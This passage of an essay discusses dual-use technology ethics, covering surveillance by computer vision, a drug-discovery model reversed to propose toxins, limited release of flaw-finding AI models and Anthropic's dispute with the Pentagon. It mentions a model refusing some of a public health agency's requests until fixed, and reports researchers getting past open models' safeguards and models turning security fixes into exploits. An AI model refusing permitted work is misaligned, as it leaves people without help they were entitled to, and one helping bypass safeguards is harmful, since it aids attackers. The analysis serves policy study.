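Still, the study makes it hard for vision researchers to say they could not have foreseen surveillance. It also suggests why some may not have thought about it. "Object" is now a normal term that often means people, as Birhane says in The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025). The reason for the word is innocent, since a program that detects 80 kinds of thing needs a general term for them. But a researcher who writes all day about tracking objects can easily forget that most of them are people.

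Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, studied the 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the field's three main conferences between 2004 and 2024. They searched the sponsors' websites, news reports and databases for links to military or surveillance work, and found them for 44 per cent. About 30 per cent of the sponsors with such links did not disclose them publicly. Google once tried to hide its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for detecting objects in drone footage.

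The 44 per cent figure is better evidence of who is interested in the research than of how much harm it does. A sponsor with a military contract has not necessarily misused anything, and a large company may have dozens of unrelated businesses. Garcia and Katirai also discuss projects that use computer vision to find landmines. Armies fund some of this work and might adapt it for fighting, but it also saves the lives of farmers and children.

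### Recognising Uyghur faces

A detector like YOLO can find a face in a crowd without revealing anything about whose it is. Other researchers have built programs for the much narrower task of recognising a person's ethnic group from their face. A paper in the journal *WIREs Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* described how to train such algorithms using pictures of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students at a university in Dalian. The Chinese government has closely watched the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and detained them in large numbers.

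In September 2019 four researchers asked the publisher, Wiley, to retract the paper, according to the Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science*. They objected to what people were likely to do with it, and did not claim that its methods or results were wrong. Wiley answered that it knew about the persecution of the Uyghurs, but that the article was "about a specific technology and not an application of that technology".

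Wiley's distinction is a poor defence of this paper, though it would be a reasonable defence of one on object detection in general, which readers might use in many different ways. Recognising Uyghur faces is already close to an application, and the most obvious user is a government that is persecuting Uyghurs. Someone might use such a program to study how faces vary or to check whether other software works equally well for every group, but researchers could pursue either aim without publishing a method for picking out a persecuted minority.

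Critics also doubted that the students had given informed consent. The Prindle Institute argues that Wiley undermined its own defence by admitting that consent mattered, because people cannot properly agree to take part without knowing what the results are for. This slightly overstates the case, since researchers need permission to use someone's photograph even for pure science. But someone who agrees to a study of faces has not agreed to help the police find their relatives, so Wiley could not fully discuss consent without discussing applications.

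### Who gains from the misuse

Criminals misuse encryption to hide, while people who misuse computer vision are mostly trying to watch others. Watching people on a large scale requires cameras, databases and staff, which governments and big companies already have. Rogaway observes that it has become cheaper to watch everyone than to work out whom to watch. A detector can process thousands of video feeds, while a guard can follow only a few screens at once.

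This is only a tendency. Encryption also protects ransomware gangs that attack hospitals, and it helps a man hide pictures of a child he has abused, though the child is the weaker party. Computer vision can help blind people find their way and help investigators identify soldiers in videos of war crimes. A maker who asks whether her work helps the weak or the strong has to ask about each likely use, because the same person can be weak in relation to some people and strong in relation to others.

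The answer still matters, because powerful people can stop others from correcting the harm they do. Police who cannot read a suspect's messages can still follow him, question his associates or plant a microphone, but a dissident whom the government tracks on every street has fewer options.

Rogaway's example is the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, which spied on political dissenters for decades and used secret recordings to try to drive Martin Luther King to suicide. In 1971 activists led by a physics professor burgled an FBI office and exposed some of this. Rogaway thinks that with today's surveillance the activists would not have dared to try, and that the authorities would promptly have caught them.

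In the weak form's inequality, this makes misuse by a government look worse than the same number of crimes by private people, because it can last longer and spread further. The government's power should not be counted again as a separate harm, except by someone who thinks domination is bad even when nobody suffers from it. A maker also has to compare governments, because the same improved detector may be tolerable where courts and newspapers can restrain the police and disastrous where they cannot.

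The Uyghur paper is much harder to defend than YOLO because people would lose much less without it. Power alone cannot explain the difference, since a government could misuse either. Giving up object detectors would mean giving up safer cars and many other good things, while hardly anyone would miss a program for recognising Uyghurs. PGP is like YOLO in this respect. It encrypts a witness's statement and a drug dealer's accounts in the same way, so Zimmermann could not have withheld it from the dealer without also withholding it from the witness.

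### What one withdrawal changes

Redmon's departure had little visible effect on detectors. *Surveying You Only Look Once (YOLO) Multispectral Object Detection Advancements* (2024) lists YOLOv3 as the last version by Redmon and Farhadi, but other researchers released a fourth within about two months of his announcement and a tenth by 2024. According to *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), YOLOv3 was still the most popular version, so people who wanted a detector could use one that Redmon had already published and could not take back.

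When Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain, millions of users lost a form of encryption because they depended on Apple to run the service. People who had downloaded PGP, by contrast, could go on using it whatever Zimmermann did. A maker who runs a service can stop or change it when she learns of misuse, but one who gives away code has to do most of her thinking before she releases it.

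Redmon may have been right to leave, as Rotblat was, and his public explanation gave other researchers an argument to consider. But if he hoped to reduce surveillance, he might have done more by staying and persuading colleagues to refuse particular projects. The 12,000 people attending a conference are unlikely to give up object detection, but the organisers could agree to reject papers on recognising persecuted minorities. Researchers might publish those papers elsewhere, but they would lose some of the prestige and funding that make such work attractive.

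## Generative AI: drug discovery, language models and software flaws

Generative AI programs produce new text, images, computer code or molecules. Redmon gave his object detector away, but companies that develop generative AI can let people use a program without giving them a copy. They therefore have to decide how to release a program as well as whether to make it.

### A drug-discovery program in reverse

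The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a conference about the misuse of new technology. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues describe what the company did next in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Its software generated molecules and scored them, adding points for a useful medical effect and subtracting points for predicted toxicity. The researchers changed the scoring to reward toxicity. In under six hours, the software generated about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. Some were known chemical weapons, and some of the new ones were predicted to be even more toxic.

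The reversal was easy because a program needs some way of recognising a harm to avoid it, and anyone who can change the program's instructions may then be able to make it aim at that harm. This applies well beyond chemistry, but only to programs that also produce things. A smoke alarm recognises fire, but nobody can burn down a house by rewiring one. The company's software could both invent molecules and rank them, so changing a minus to a plus was enough. Drug developers can't avoid the problem by leaving toxicity out of the ranking, because they would then design poisonous medicines by accident.

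Urbina and colleagues published the experiment as a warning and withheld the details needed to repeat it. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug research, points out that the experiment therefore showed how easily people can redirect such a program but did not establish how toxic its proposals are.

Critics thought the danger was still a long way off. The chemist Derek Lowe, who blogs for *Science*, pointed out that anyone who wants to poison people can already use a known agent. The cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 used sarin, which chemists had discovered in the 1930s. An attacker would still have to make a new molecule, survive making it and find a way to deliver it, and a list of 40,000 candidates helps little with any of that. The critics are probably right that this program added little to the danger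 from small groups. A state weapons programme, which already has chemists and equipment, might gain more from a new idea.

Urbina and colleagues admitted that they had never thought about misuse before the invitation, although they had worked on drug discovery for many years. A developer of similar software could have said the same in 2021, but now that the experiment is public, she could hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable. Urbina and colleagues suggest that developers offer such programs through an online service, so that they can control who uses them.

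### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI had already tried a gradual release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. Language models write by repeatedly predicting the next word. The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two young computer scientists had published their own copy, and OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse.

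Some researchers had called the delay a publicity stunt, and the lack of misuse seemed to prove them right. But OpenAI had to decide in February, when nobody knew how people would use the model, and waiting nine months deprived people of little because the program had few urgent uses. The delay also produced some evidence that releasing the full model would add little harm. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people found its writing only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version.

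The stakes have risen as AI models have become better at hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* describes a study that found GPT-2 could complete hacking tasks that would take a human expert about 30 seconds, while the best models of early 2026 could complete tasks that would take an expert about three hours.

### Limiting access to models that find flaws

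A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an intruder do something the program's owner never intended. Owners have to find flaws to repair them, and intruders look for the same flaws to break in. A model that is good at finding them is useful to both without any modification.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws and build complete attacks by itself. The company gave access only to selected defenders of important software, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). OpenAI gives defenders early access to its models through a scheme called Daybreak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to register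 before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

The Chinese company Z.ai chose a much shorter restriction for GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find vulnerabilities and announced in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let selected security partners use the model first and held back its weights for two weeks. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model. After the two weeks, Z.ai let everyone download the weights.

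Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the British government's AI Security Institute had reached a similar view of earlier open models. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban anyone or withdraw the model.

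Open weights also do a lot of good. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company, and the supplier cannot change or discontinue the model. Safety researchers can study an open model in ways that a closed service does not allow. Restricted access also lets a company decide who counts as a trustworthy defender. A large bank will qualify more easily than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program in his spare time, although a flaw in the volunteer's program may endanger the bank.

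### How long the head start lasts

A restriction works only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier on its hacking tests. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gave a slightly longer estimate. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of cybersecurity ability, against 165 for Mythos Preview, but warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

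Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared general ability rather than hacking ability. On 3 December the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Such estimates differ partly because they are made at different times. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared.

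The true gaps may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. But an unreleased model gives outside defenders extra time only if its owner uses it to help them.

Anthropic's restriction gave the chosen defenders a head start of less than five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai could argue that another company would soon have published a similar model anyway. Kimi's weights came out about ten weeks after GLM-5.3's, and early tests suggested that Kimi might be even better at this kind of work. If so, Z.ai gave attackers such a model about ten weeks early, which is much less than giving them one they would never otherwise have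 had. But if every developer makes this argument, the least cautious developer decides for all of them, as in the unilateralist's curse.

### What a few months buy

Let D be the number of days defenders need to find the flaws in a system, repair them and get the repairs to users. Let A be the number of days attackers need once they have an equally good model, and L the defenders' head start. The system is then vulnerable for

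D − L − A days,

or not at all if the result is zero or less. Suppose the head start is 140 days and attackers need 10. A phone maker that can update all its phones within 60 days is safe, though without the head start its customers would have been in danger for 50 days. A hospital that needs 500 days to replace the software in its scanners is in danger for 350 days instead of 490. The same delay can protect one organisation completely and leave another vulnerable for most of a year.

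Fixes protect only the users who install them, so giving defenders a head start achieves almost nothing for software that nobody updates. Publishing a fix can also put users at greater risk until they install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser before the fixes had reached users. They report that similar attempts against Chrome failed, and they make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. They recommend keeping fixes private until users can install them and delivering them faster.

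Some evidence suggests that people exaggerated the danger. In early October 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". By then GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Later that month companies disclosed a wave of serious flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He expects a costly and turbulent period of repairs rather than a collapse.

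Lambert is right that the worst predictions have not come true, but GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened in April. By the time its weights came out, defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. The mild results might mean that the danger was small, or that the defenders' head start worked. The wave of disclosures is just as ambiguous, because defenders also disclose the flaws they find and repair.

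### When publishing helps defence

Computer security experts have long argued about whether to publish the flaws they find. Most now tell the software's owner first and publish after the owner has had time to repair the flaw. Publication warns users and pressures slow companies, so it often helps defenders more than attackers.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warn AI researchers against borrowing this conclusion. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), they argue that the effect of publishing depends on how much it helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge, would soon find it themselves or cannot use it. Defenders gain a lot if they would otherwise not have known about the danger, have people to work on it, and can find an effective solution and spread it easily.

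Ordinary software flaws do well on most of these points. A programmer can often write a repair within days, and copying it to millions of computers costs almost nothing. But many uses of AI exploit people instead of programs. If a criminal imitates a daughter's voice to ask her father for money, no similar repair can make the father immune to the deception. He can learn to be suspicious, but only slowly, and he may then distrust his daughter when she really needs help.

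Defence is much slower in biology than in software, because vaccines take so long to reach people, but attack is also harder. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, observe that setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, while anyone can start using a ready-made language model for very little. Far more people can therefore use a dangerous method published in software than one published in biology, but the few who can use a biological method may do harm that nobody can repair for years.

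The cost of laboratory work gives some protection against misuse, and AI may weaken it. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper, describes models trained on biological data that can increasingly predict results scientists used to get by trial and error. A model that helps design a treatment for flu may also help someone make flu more dangerous. The paper examines reviews of risks and benefits that take place before a model is finished. There is a good case for reviewing biological models this early, because a few months' warning helps much less when a defence takes years to develop.

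Releasing a model that finds flaws also differs from publishing a single flaw, which the program's owner can repair and tell everybody about. Someone who downloads the model can look for flaws in any program, including old ones that no longer have an owner. But programmers can use the same model to check new software before they sell it, and attackers would then find fewer flaws. Happe and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, although in the long run the technology may bring security testing to organisations that could never afford it. Delaying release is therefore more valuable than it would be if attackers kept their advantage permanently.

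### Stopping misuse downstream

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think developers and regulators pay too much attention to the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model lacks. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A phishing email may read just like an ordinary message from a bank, and the harmful part is the link, which the criminal can add later. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse to write many ordinary business emails.

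Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong close to where the harm happens. Email companies can scan for dangerous links, browsers can block fake websites, and firms that make DNA to order can check what customers request. These defences work whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or none at all, and they do not depend on every developer being careful.

Ament and colleagues provide some support for this view. They described their attacks on Firefox as a security exercise but otherwise acted just as a real attacker would have, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. A plausible request to a model doesn't show whether the person making it is allowed to test the software.

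But a company can check who its customers are, as Anthropic and OpenAI do when they make organisations register. Registration supplies some of the missing information about circumstances, and the companies can also ban a customer who lied. The argument is therefore much stronger against relying on a model's refusals than against restricting access.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, has a more practical objection to restrictions. He argues that open models were catching up so fast that nobody could keep these abilities from malicious people any longer. He was agreeing with the security agencies of the "Five Eyes", an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, which urged organisations to prepare. Their advice is sensible, but restrictions are still useful because they give organisations time to follow it.

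Downstream defence also shifts the expense of protection from the maker to the possible victims. A hospital that has to hire security staff because of a new model did not choose to release it and may get nothing from it. Restricting access to a model for a few months may be one of the modest precautions that the weak form requires of a maker, even if other people could prevent more harm. Keeping it closed for ever is a much greater sacrifice, since everyone loses the benefits of open weights, and is harder to justify once similar models are freely available.

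### Papers that recognise the danger

Academic researchers, like AI companies, build AI that others may misuse. Some build AI agents that break into computer systems. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a series of actions by itself. Researchers usually intend these agents for penetration testing, in which an owner pays or allows someone to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

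In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined what 54 papers on such agents reported about ethics. In 57 per cent of the papers, the researchers recognised that their work was dual use, but only 15 per cent reported a concrete countermeasure. The countermeasures Happe and Cito counted were disclosing a vulnerability, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, and advising defenders specifically about attacks by language models. Including general advice, such as telling organisations to secure their systems better, raises the share to 33 per cent.

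The researchers took much more care to protect their own laboratories. In 91 per cent of the papers they described some protection against accidents, such as running the agent on an isolated network or having a person approve its actions. These measures do not stop a criminal who gets hold of the agent. Happe and colleagues make the same point about human approval in general, since a criminal can approve the attack.

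Half of the papers released code or the instructions given to the model. Of these, 70 per cent mentioned dual use, compared with 44 per cent of the papers that released neither. Sharing code has good reasons behind it, because other scientists need it to check the results and defenders can study it. Going ahead despite a recognised danger is consistent with the weak form if the benefits are large enough. But only 7 per cent of the papers weighed the harms against the benefits and stated a decision.

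The figures measure what researchers wrote down, which may be less than what they did. Another 43 per cent of the papers did not mention whether the code was available, and some of those researchers may have kept it private out of caution. Happe and Cito also made a very generous count, treating all silence about the code as a countermeasure and protecting the laboratory as a sign of recognising dual use. With those assumptions, 96 per cent of the papers were counted as recognising the danger and 70 per cent as acting on it, which is a much smaller gap.

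Most of the papers came out before 2026, when the main security conferences adopted stricter ethics rules. All six conferences that Happe and Cito checked may now reject papers that break their rules. USENIX Security, one of the six, requires authors to describe how they have reduced the risks or to list the risks that remain. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will be enough, because authors can satisfy most of them by writing about possible harms. They want conferences to ask what authors have done about releasing code and helping defenders, and they want authors to consider how future models will change the risk. Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that better models would make their agents easier to abuse, although connecting an agent to a newer model usually makes it more capable.

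In nine papers, researchers deliberately got around a language model's safeguards, and none of them told the company that made the model. Telling the company would have taken only an email, and it is standard practice when a security researcher finds a flaw in ordinary software.

### Who answers for an autonomous attack

When a person breaks into a computer with an ordinary hacking tool, it is fairly easy to say who did what. Happe and colleagues argue that AI agents make this harder, because one company trains the language model, somebody else builds the tool around it and a third person tells the tool to attack. They describe three kinds of unpredictability. Nobody can fully predict or explain the agent's decisions, nobody can set firm limits on their effects, and the tool's makers cannot know who will use it, because using it takes so little skill.

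Older tools had some of these features but not all at once. For example, a scanner may have unpredictable effects on a power station's machinery, but few people can get near enough to use it there. That limit does not apply to an agent that anyone can run against any target.

A toolmaker who publishes a program that breaks into computers without human help should expect some people to use it on computers they have no right to enter. She is not excused because she did not train the model, choose the target or know exactly what the agent would do, since she could foresee the misuse without knowing its details. The tool's unpredictability makes this worse, because it may also damage systems that its user never meant to touch.

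Each party is responsible for what it controls, and that responsibility doesn't shrink as more people join in. The model's developer can decide who gets access and watch for misuse. The toolmaker can decide whether to publish the code, and she can make the tool require proof of permission before it attacks anything. A criminal with the code could remove that check, so it would work best if she kept the tool on her own servers.

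Happe and colleagues suggest that a toolmaker ought to withhold a tool if it helps attackers much more than it helps defenders. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the hacker tradition of publishing everything. Their test is close to the weak form of the dual-use argument and as hard to apply as that form usually is, because the answer depends on how many organisations will repair their systems before criminals learn to use the tool. A toolmaker who cannot estimate that number can still give the tool to defenders first and publish it later if their experience suggests that this is safe.

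## AI companies and military use

Unlike someone who publishes a hacking tool for anyone to download, a company that sells AI to an army knows its customer, can ask what the software is for and can decline the sale. Military use is therefore easy to foresee, and the disagreement is about which military uses are unjustified and who should decide. Google's employees argued with their managers about this in 2018, and Anthropic and the American government argued about it in court in 2026.

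### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The project's software picked out vehicles, people and other objects in the footage. Google helped build it and described the work as "non-offensive" because the software only flagged images for a person to review.

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that the company would never build warfare technology. A senior manager had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that the military could easily use it to help with both once Google had delivered it.

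The employees were right that the assurance was weak, since a program finds a truck in the same way whether the analyst wants to protect it or bomb it. But human review matters. Suppose a program examines 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters, and classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It will flag 99 fighters and, by mistake, 99 civilians. A weapon that fired at everyone it flagged would kill as many civilians as fighters. A careful analyst might spare most of those civilians, but one with two seconds for each picture might just agree with the program.

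In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. Pichai then published principles under which Google would not build weapons, or other technology whose principal purpose was to injure people or directly help someone injure them. The principles also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The pledge resembles Forge's test of primary purpose and is just as hard to apply to a program that finds things. Whether the pledge would have ruled out Maven depends on how direct the help has to be. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

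In February 2025, Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. Google still promised to respect international law and human rights, and to check that the benefits of its work substantially outweighed the risks.

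Google had thus replaced something like the strong form of the dual-use argument with the weak form. One good reason for the change is that a ban on weapons also rules out helping a democracy shoot down missiles aimed at its cities. But outsiders, who could tell fairly easily whether Google was keeping its promise not to make weapons, can't easily tell whether it is weighing benefits and risks honestly, especially when the work is secret.

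### Anthropic's two conditions

Unlike the protesters at Google, Anthropic wanted military customers. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

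In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that legislators had not written the surveillance laws with AI in mind. For example, an agency may lawfully hold scattered records about a person that nobody has time to read together, but an AI model could combine such records for millions of people.

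According to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities*, Pentagon officials said they already did not permit either use. They objected to a private company telling the military how to use its systems.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since Hegseth was treating Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

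Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called Anthropic "hostile" in a memorandum, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

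### The two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes.

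On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rested on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law mentions manipulation alongside sabotage, she thought it covered only deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

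Because the laws differ, both courts could be right about what counts as a supply-chain risk. They disagree more directly about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) includes the majority's best evidence. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract and kept negotiating until Anthropic refused the new term. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic's opinions alone caused the break. But a failed negotiation is a much better explanation for a Pentagon decision to stop buying Claude than for Hegseth telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

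On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified work while the case was still in court.

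### Who controls a model after delivery

Anthropic's position rests on the principle, which most people accept in other trades, that a supplier who can foresee and limit a harmful use should do so. The government replied that a supplier with that much power over a military system is a danger. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing necessary work.

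The government had some reason to worry. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, an officer facing a missile attack might have had to call a company for permission to respond. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a commander might still wonder whether the company would object to a future one.

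Anthropic had much less control than these worries suggest. In the California case, nobody disputed that the company could not see the military's requests, change the model or shut it down after delivery. Each new version of Claude is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. The appeals majority answered that Anthropic did not need a "kill switch", because it shapes every new version through training and the military cannot keep using old models indefinitely.

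So a supplier mostly has power over the next version of its model. That gives the customer time to test the new model, keep the old one or find another supplier. But tests can miss problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, and it refused some of the agency's requests until the company helped fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could kill people.

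But any supplier's model carries this danger. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the majority judges called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Competitors' models are black boxes too, and in California the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than they were. The only remaining question was whether the government could trust Anthropic. A company's open refusal of a contract term is some evidence that it may withhold future models, but poor evidence that it will secretly sabotage one.

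### Refusing, and the case for taking part

A maker who refuses to supply an army assumes that she will lose control of her product once she delivers it, and that the army cannot easily get the same thing elsewhere. The first assumption is often right, but the second is usually wrong for AI. Bowne surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023) and found that they regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer. He counted contract law and purchasing procedures among the biggest obstacles. Bowne is a military lawyer, and he finished his study before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon almost as soon as Anthropic lost its own, which suggests that willing suppliers are still easy to find.

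A developer who publishes a model may never get the chance to refuse its military use. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* describes a demonstration in which Palantir used an open language model from EleutherAI, a research group, to suggest courses of action on a battlefield. Nothing suggests that EleutherAI designed the model for war.

The best reason for AI companies to do military work is that some armies are defending people who would otherwise be conquered or killed. Russia had far more conventional weapons than Ukraine when it invaded in 2022. Ukrainians made up some of the difference with commercial technology, including drones that could partly steer themselves and face-recognition software that helped find Russian infiltrators. Civilians used a government app to report what they saw of the invasion. A company that refuses all military work also refuses to help Ukraine,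 and its refusal does not disarm Russia. The deaths it could have prevented count against refusing, even though Forge would not blame the company for them.

Wars also require quick decisions by people who can be held accountable. Voters in a democracy can remove a government that fights badly or unjustly, but not the head of an AI company. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that control of military operations belonged to the president and the Pentagon, not to a technology company (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). It would be alarming if a few executives could decide which wars their country was able to fight, however good their intentions. Galliott's argument that careful designers should stay and make weapons safer applies here too.

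Together these are strong reasons for a company to work with a democratic army fighting in self-defence. They are much weaker reasons to help with an unjust war or with surveillance of the voters who are supposed to hold the government to account. Anthropic accepted most of the case for taking part, since it supplied the military for about two years and said that it had never objected to a particular operation. Its supporters in court included both retired senior officers and employees of Google and OpenAI.

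### Supplying with conditions

A company that attaches conditions assumes that the customer will keep its word, or that somebody will notice if it does not. Anthropic's two conditions were promises in a contract. The company had no technical means to enforce them and could not see what the military did with Claude. The version for government users recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

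A customer's promise not to misuse a model still has some value. It gives an official a reason to hesitate before breaking the contract, and it gives a colleague who knows about the breach something definite to report. The supplier can also withhold its next model if it finds out. But these effects are modest, and a supplier that expects a customer to lie should refuse to sell to it.

Enforcing stronger conditions could give a supplier the power that the Pentagon feared, because the supplier would have to watch how people use the system or build in a way to stop them. The two sides could reduce this problem by having an independent inspector check for breaches. The supplier could also train the limits into the model before delivery and let the customer test them, so that the limits would not surprise anyone in an emergency. Neither arrangement would satisfy a government that rejects the limits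 themselves.

*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* recommends three precautions that can reduce a developer's responsibility for foreseeable uses in war, or even remove it:

- The developer can have novices and experts attempt the same military tasks with the model, to find out how much it adds to what each group can do.
- It can hide a mark in the model's weights, so that investigators who get hold of a copy can trace where it came from.
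- It can monitor how people use the model and report dangerous uses to a body that governments would set up.

The paper covers civilian systems that other people turn to military ends and excludes systems designed for security work. A company that sells a special version to the military can foresee military use even more clearly, but two of the precautions would help it much less. A hidden mark is not needed to identify the maker of a model that the Pentagon bought openly, and the developer cannot monitor use on a classified network unless the government allows it. The remaining precaution, testing, can show what a model can do but not how the customer will choose to use it. The developer therefore has to decide before delivery how far it trusts the customer, and good testing does not excuse it if that trust was unreasonable.

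### Supplying without conditions

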